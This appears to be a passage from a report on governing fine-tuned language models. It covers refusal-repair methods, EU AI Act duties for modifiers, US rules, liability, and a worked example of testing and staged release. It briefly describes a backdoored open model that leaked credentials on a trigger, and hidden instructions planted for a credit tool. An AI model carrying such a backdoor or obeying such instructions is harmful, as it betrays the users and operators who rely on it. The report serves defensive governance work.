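| SafeLoRA | The LoRA update and the developer's pretrained and chat weights | Modifiers of models whose developer released both |
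| SafeMERGE | The same, plus an adapter trained on safety examples | Teams that can train a small adapter |
| SPECTRA | The starting and tuned weights, plus harmful and harmless prompts | Teams that can record activations and edit weights |
| Unlearning | The tuned weights, examples to forget and keep, and training hardware | Teams that can train the model again |
| Steering | Access to activations while the model runs, and calibration prompts | Usually teams that run the model themselves |
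| Filters | The text going in and out | Almost anyone, including customers of hosted models |

Seth and colleagues recommend retraining with protections if the organisation controls the training. If it has only a finished model with editable weights and suitable references, they suggest trying a quick weight repair first, then SafeLoRA or NPO if the repair is not enough. If the weights are locked, they recommend steering and filters, although customers of hosted models usually can't access the activations that most steering needs. Their library is free for research, evaluation and audits, but commercial use needs a separate licence.

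They based this advice on models they had fine-tuned themselves, with known data and settings. They have not shown that it works for a model from a public hub with no training records. A hospital using such a model might not know which starting model to use as a reference.

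## Legal responsibility for a modified model

If a hospital's fine-tuned assistant gives a dangerous answer, the hospital, the model's developer or both may be legally responsible. In the EU, this depends largely on who counts as the provider under the AI Act, the main law on AI there, in force since August 2024. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

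A modifier can become the provider of a general-purpose model, depending mainly on how much computing power it used for training. Very few modifiers are likely to train enough for this to happen. A modifier can also become the provider of a high-risk system, depending on what the system is for and how it has changed. A lender, employer or hospital could become one without training anything.

### The dates that now apply

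The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

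| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices |

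Article 25, which sets out when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, is among the postponed provisions. A bank that adapts a model for credit scoring in December 2026 therefore has about a year before the duties of such a provider can apply to it.

High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Neither the new article nor its recital specifies whether fine-tuning on new data counts as such a change. The exemption could discourage repairs, since a lender might hesitate to restore refusals that its model had lost if doing so brought the whole system under the Act.

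### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines published in July by the European Commission (2025), a model legally remains the same model if its own provider continues to train it, but different rules apply if someone else does.

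A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. Systemic risk means large-scale danger from the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model can pose it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission assumes a significant change when the modifier's training used more than a third of the computing used for the original model. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives fallback thresholds for modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure: a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

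It is less clear whether a modifier below the one-third threshold could become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as the dividing line, while Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls it an indicative criterion. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind the courts.

A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The original provider may still have duties for the original model. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The modifier of a model without systemic risk could therefore meet all these duties without checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

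### Working out the threshold

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes all the model's weights on 10 million tokens, or 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

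The hospital's training compute is 500,000 times below the threshold, and it would need to train on five trillion tokens to reach it. Its compute is also about 70,000 times below the fallback threshold of a third of 10²³. LoRA uses somewhat less compute because the software doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights.

Yet much less training can change a model's safety behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, five epochs on 100 ordinary examples removed most refusals from a Llama model of this size. If those examples averaged 100 tokens, the run took about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Connecting a model to documents or tools involves no training, but it can also weaken the model's refusals.

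### Should computing power or behaviour decide?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is predictability. A company can estimate before training whether it will exceed the threshold, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models and that small modifications shouldn't bring undue burdens.

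A threshold based on behaviour would be hard to apply. Safety scores vary with the random seed and the test prompts, so a company's legal status could depend on chance or on its choice of test. The company would also have to run the safety tests to learn whether it had any duties, and running those tests is a large part of the burden the Commission wanted to spare small modifiers.

The argument for a behavioural test is that training compute is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests, as the large safety changes in the 100-model study suggest. Such a test could also cover changes to prompts, documents and tools.

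Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned the release of systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if this outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The EU lists refusal training among the possible safeguards. A company that fine-tunes an image model for a virtual fitting room and weakens its refusals could plausibly break this rule, however little computing it used.

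The compute threshold seems reasonable for deciding who has to write a model's documentation, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is still safe. A duty to test the model before and after adaptation would address changes in safety behaviour more directly, and the law could impose it without treating everyone who modifies a model as a model provider.

### When a modifier becomes the provider of a high-risk system

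The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside safety assessment, or if its purpose is on a list in the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as credit scoring, CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system,
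- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends CVs to the system with a prompt template and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights. The lender with the credit-risk assistant would probably be in the same position, even if it had used only a system prompt.

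In another of Schnurr's examples, staff in a personnel department use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. It is unclear whether that makes their employer a provider. An agent could also start contributing to hiring decisions even if nobody deployed it for that purpose, and Schnurr argues that Article 25 doesn't suit such cases well. The poisons unit's position depends partly on medical-device law, since its assistant would be high-risk if it counted as a device that needs outside assessment.

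The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the guidelines, though not strictly binding, to influence regulators.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose the system was assessed for. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

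Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, adds attendance and performance records, and has it analyse video recordings. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less certain whether lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page would count as one, or whether retraining the tool on the last twelve months of applications would, even if retraining slightly shifted its accuracy between demographic groups.

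A provider can avoid some reassessments by describing future changes in the first assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance. The scope of the first assessment therefore affects how much work customers have to do later, so a hospital that plans to retrain a purchased system should ask the vendor before signing whether the assessment covers retraining.

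Changing one system can also impair another that nobody modified. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance. The same risk score now indicates a slightly different level of risk, so the alarm system may perform worse, although neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

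Schnurr wants official guidance to list the kinds of change that could matter, including fine-tuning on different data, new tools, revised system prompts and altered filters. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published the analysis in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in clear and limited duties. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

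General EU product guidance lets a manufacturer skip repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This is much harder to apply to fine-tuning than to a machine with a new motor guard, because training on loan decisions can also change how a model answers requests for malware. A modifier would need to run the old tests again to show that the other behaviour hadn't changed, so the guidance wouldn't reduce the amount of testing.

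### What the original provider owes the modifier

When a modifier becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must still help the modifier. The Digital Omnibus specifies that this help can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the modifier targeted access for testing. It also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for smaller companies).

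However, the original provider doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a term could take on all the provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them. The term doesn't necessarily protect the original provider either. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote them. The original system could then count as high-risk from the start.

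The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or tool for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their licence is open. It is unclear how a hospital that downloads an open-weight model would get anything beyond the standard licence.

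A useful agreement for the poisons unit would cover safety test results for the exact starting model, notice before the supplier changes or retires that model, and permission to run harmful test prompts.

### Duties of organisations that only use a system

A hospital that buys a high-risk system and uses it as supplied remains a deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

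Deployers must generally also tell people when a system for one of the listed uses makes or helps make decisions about them. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use credit scoring, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties begin on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

Every deployer, whatever the level of risk, already has a duty concerning its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use the technology sensibly. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough of this knowledge. The Digital Omnibus weakened the duty, so that organisations must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

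These rules leave a gap for ordinary assistants. The travel company whose booking model starts answering malware requests is far below the compute threshold, and its system is unlikely to be high-risk. Neither test requires the company to check whether the model's refusals have weakened.

### US rules for medical devices and banks

US medical-device law lets a manufacturer get approval for changes in advance. Congress added this option in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which contains a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application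 if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

For a diagnostic model, the plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that accuracy stays above a set level for every age group. It could also limit how many refusals the model loses. The plan resembles the EU exemption for changes foreseen in the first assessment, but the manufacturer must state in advance how it will test each change. The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital that fine-tunes a vendor's device on its own initiative can't rely on it. The rules also apply only to software that counts as a medical device, which excludes many AI assistants used for administrative work.

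Bank supervisors have approached the problem through the bank's own controls. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk. It asked banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers, monitor its results, and validate it again after material changes. It also asked banks to validate models they bought, even when the vendor kept some details secret. Under this guidance, a bank that fine-tuned a credit assistant couldn't rely on the vendor's safety tests alone.

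The 2011 text long predates language models, and it defined a model mainly in terms of quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score better than a chatbot. Supervisors sometimes replace such guidance, so a bank needs to check which version applies to it and whether that version covers generative AI.

Both regimes are based on how a change affects, or might affect, a product's performance, rather than on training compute. This is possible partly because they deal with known uses, for which a manufacturer or bank can define good performance. A general-purpose model has no single use, so an equivalent rule is harder to write.

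### Who pays for harm

Liability law, separately from regulatory duties, determines who compensates an injured person. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others is liable as a manufacturer.

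Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model into a medical assistant and sells it to clinics, and the assistant's advice injures a patient. The company can avoid liability if it proves that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. That may be difficult when fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the model. The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. Test results from before and after fine-tuning could be important evidence for either side.

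The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so someone refused credit by a credit assistant because of their religion would need to use equality law or another route. The modifier and the developer can agree by contract which of them finally bears the cost, but they can't take away the injured person's rights under the directive.

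## Approving, documenting and monitoring adapted models

A hypothetical broadband company fine-tunes an open-weight model on 6,000 of its past support chats. It wants the model to answer billing questions, book engineers and use a tool to credit customers up to £30 for lost service. Testing will produce a set of percentages, and someone then has to decide whether they show that the model is good enough to use with real customers.

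If a company doesn't assign someone to decide whether to approve an adapted model, the engineers who built it will probably decide themselves, after weeks of watching it do its main task well. The company can avoid this by giving the decision to other people and setting the standard for approval before any results arrive.

### Who does what

| Role | In the example | Work | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
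| Model provider | The developer that released the weights | Publishes the model, its known weaknesses and new versions | None over this use |
| Adapting team | Three engineers | Record the baseline, train, test and repair | Propose a version |
| Business owner | The head of customer service | Describes the users, the task and the possible harms | Accepts the remaining risk and signs |
| Independent reviewer | A risk officer outside customer service | Checks the tests and keeps some prompts secret | Can block the release |

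The head of customer service signs the approval because they can switch the service off. They also gain from the launch, so the reviewer needs the power to block it, not just comment on it.

How much of the safety work the provider does depends on how the company gets its model. In 2024, the non-profit Partnership on AI mapped which organisations involved in open models could take which safety measures. Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on the same question in October 2026, which Markovic describes in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A company that runs an open-weight model itself may have to supply the guardrails and security monitoring that often come with a closed one.

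The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that self-hosted models may come without a provider's contractual promise to cover losses from harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. It advises organisations to set up their own human review, documentation and technical checks.

### The guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA

Open weights alone don't make a system riskier. Writing for Microsoft, Scovetta (2026) argues in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* that open and closed models can share many of the same risks, and that the deployment determines how those risks play out.

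The guidance has five categories of risk, divided into 30 narrower types. In the broadband company's chats, the five might include:

- cybersecurity: a message with hidden instructions for the credit tool
- data protection: another household's address in a reply
- content: an insult
- human and AI interaction: a customer who cancels a contract because of a wrong answer
- bias: smaller credits for people with foreign names

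A test of refusals covers little of that list.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a model came from before testing it. The company uses a cryptographic signature to check that its copy matches the file the developer published. If the developer didn't sign the file, the company records that as an open risk, because someone may have altered the file and behavioural tests can miss this. Markovic reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, which then handed over a project's credentials whenever a trigger appeared.

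A valid signature on the developer's model shows that the company has the right file, but not that the model is safe. The signature also doesn't cover the weights that fine-tuning produces, so the engineers need to record a digital fingerprint of their own version too.

NVIDIA and its partners released Model Risk Bench, an open suite of tests. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains that the suite groups risks into categories and has tests for each. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026), a Chinese news report, companies can use the suite to choose a model, assess it, train in specific protections and assess it again. Cisco contributed tools for checking tool calls and protecting personal information. But no general suite is likely to test whether a customer deserves a £30 credit, so the company has to write that test itself.

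### What model cards leave out

The company's main source of information about its starting model is probably the model card, a page that the developer publishes with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation, but documentation did differ by developer, with Meta and Google using more safety-related terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

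The 75.2% figure may make the cards' safety documentation look better than it is. Chae and colleagues searched for safety keywords, and their list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would contain a match.

They also found that safety sections often give only broad warnings, without explaining how the developer tested the model or when its safety behaviour fails. Developers rarely disclose in any standard way whether another model wrote the training examples or scored the answers, so customers can't tell where the model's refusals came from. Use policies are often weak too, because 61.4% of the models have permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room to restrict use.

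Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with entries that a reader can check.

| Part of the card | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Origins | The starting model and version, any merging, and other models that supplied data or feedback |
| Safety training | Each stage of training, and whether people or AI gave the feedback |
| Observed behaviour | Responses to direct, reworded, role-played and gradually escalating harmful requests, with the test size, judge and date |
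| Particular fields | Behaviour on medical, legal, financial, self-harm and child-safety requests |
| Gaps | Known failures and anything untested, such as tool use or other languages |
| Later changes | Which entries still hold after a modification and which need new tests |

The results apply to only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again, even after a seemingly minor change, and write a new card instead of copying the old one. This is the most useful part of the proposal for the broadband company, whose card would otherwise describe the model as it was before fine-tuning.

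However, the suggested minimum is too little, because it requires only a spot check of key scenarios and makes numerical benchmarks optional. If a model's refusal rate fell from 94% to 82%, a spot check of 20 harmful prompts would still show at least 18 refusals more than a quarter of the time, so it could easily miss the drop.

### Baseline, failure and repair

Before training, the engineers run the starting model with the prompt, documents and tools that the finished service will use, and save every answer. The head of customer service and the reviewer then agree on the required results, based on the company's target policy. For refusals, they require a loss of less than two percentage points, with the whole 95% interval below that limit.

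| Test | Starting model | Required | Plain fine-tuning | Safety vector added | Retrained with new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (2,000) | 94.0% | Loss under 2 points | 82.0% | 96.1% | 93.6% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding requests refused (400) | 3.0% | At most 5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Customer questions answered correctly (500) | 71.2% | At least 88% | 91.0% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
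| Simulated chats with an undeserved credit (300) | 1.0% | At most 2% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 1.3% |

Plain fine-tuning produces the best support agent, but that agent fails two tests. The undeserved credits result from the choice of training data, as in the motor-claims example. The engineers kept only chats that customers rated highly, which left out most of the chats in which staff declined a credit.

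They try a safety vector first because it takes seconds. The vector restores the refusals, but the model now declines questions such as "How do I kill my son's connection at bedtime?", and it still gives credits too freely. So they retrain from the starting model, adding to the training data harmful requests with refusals, harmless requests that resemble them, and 400 chats in which staff rightly declined a credit.

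The retrained version passes. Compared with the starting model, 48 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 40 changed the other way, so the estimated drop in the refusal rate is between −0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. Because the engineers compared three versions on the same prompts, the reviewer tests the retrained version again on prompts the engineers have never seen.

### What fine-tuning services check

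If the company had tuned a hosted model, the provider would probably have run checks too. According to its 2025 documentation, OpenAI tested each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocked any model that failed too often in one of them. Microsoft's documentation said that it scanned the training data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, then ran simulated conversations with the tuned model. If the rate of harmful answers was too high, the customer couldn't deploy the model.

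Screening training data cannot catch every example that weakens refusals, since harmless examples can do so too. Testing the finished model detects this more directly. But the provider sets the pass mark, which may allow the model to be considerably less safe than the starting model, and general harm categories don't cover a company's rules on credits. A customer should treat a pass as a minimum and still run its own comparison with the starting model.

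### Sign-off, staged release and rollback

The head of customer service approves one exact combination of weights, system prompt, documents, tools and users. The signed record lists the fingerprint of the weights, the test results, the known weaknesses and the date by which the company must review the approval. One weakness is that the model still fails to refuse 6.4% of the harmful test requests.

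For two weeks the model only drafts replies, which staff check and send. It then handles 5% of the company's 4,000 daily chats on its own, then 25%, then all of them. At the 5% stage, a fault that affects one chat in 200 will occur about once a day, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 has only a 13% chance of occurring in a week. Staged release therefore limits the damage from common faults but often misses rare ones.

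The company also decides in advance to switch the model off if it reveals another customer's details even once, or if more than 3% of a sample of 400 chats contain an undeserved credit. At the 25% stage, staff find undeserved credits in 20 of the 400 chats, or 5%, so the engineers send all chats back to staff and look for the cause. They find that the document index now includes a new page about compensation for a regional power cut, and the model is applying it to everyone.

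Restoring an earlier set of weights would not have fixed this. A rollback also has to restore the documents, prompt, tools and any stored memory, and it doesn't recover the credits. Customers of hosted models can't return to a version that the provider has retired.

### When to test again

| Change | Why the old results may not hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Similar datasets can cause very different losses of refusal | Every test, compared with the original starting model |
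| New provider version | Two models can react differently to the same training | A new baseline, then every test |
| New tool | A model may carry out a request with a tool that it declines in chat | Simulated tasks with the tool, including forbidden ones |
| New user group | Refusal can weaken in one language while it improves in another | Tests in the new users' language and on their likely requests |
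| New documents or memory | Added text can change answers without any training | Harmful and task-specific requests that draw on the new text |

Correcting a phone number on one page should not require a full retest. If it did, staff would soon start making changes without reporting them. The company still needs a scheduled retest, perhaps every three months, to catch unreported changes. Scheduled retests matter more with a hosted model, which the provider may update without notice.

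### Monitoring and incident reports

Customers who receive undeserved credits have little reason to complain, so staff look for these errors by reading 50 random chats a day, including the tool calls. At the tested rate of 1.3%, they should find about two undeserved credits every three days, so a sudden increase would stand out.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes tools that make a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity safer. The broadband company runs its own model, so it could monitor all four, but a customer of a hosted model often sees only inputs and outputs. Tools for reading internal activity are still in development. IT之家 reports that Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on a tool that looks for signs of harmful intent. NVIDIA already offers guardrail software that screens for attempts to get around content rules while a model is running.

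Staff also need one place to report incidents. A useful report records the exact version of the system, the full input with any documents and tool calls, the harm, the people affected and what the company did about it. The reviewer should see every report. If the starting model has the same fault, its developer should see the report too. The company may also have to tell customers or a regulator. The engineers then add the failed request, with several variations, to the test set for the next version.

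### Costs for small organisations

Computing power for a repair can be cheap, but people's time costs more. Scale AI spent about $186 on 27 GPU-hours to train a model to decline profiling. The broadband company tested four models on 3,200 prompts each, which produced 12,800 answers. Checking 300 answers per model by hand, at a minute each, would take 20 hours, and writing good tests would take longer.

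A garden centre with nine employees can't do all this, but it can make most of it unnecessary. It could use a system prompt instead of fine-tuning, have staff send every reply, and give the model no tool that spends money. If it does fine-tune, it could run 300 harmful prompts from a public set before and after, which is enough to detect a 12-point fall in the refusal rate but not a two-point one. Someone outside the project could act as reviewer for a day.

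Documentation has drawbacks too. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model card readers have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. That is true of the broadband company's engineers but may not be true of the garden centre. Developers also write their own cards and may leave out bad results. Outside audits could partly correct this.

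There is no evidence that these controls reduce harm. Experiments show that tests can detect lost refusals and that repairs can restore some of them, but they have not shown that companies with sign-offs, safety cards or staged releases harm fewer people. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse of models with more and less detailed documentation, but acknowledge that causation would be hard to establish. Developers who document their models well are probably more careful in other ways too. Companies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many faults they caught at each stage and how many reached customers.
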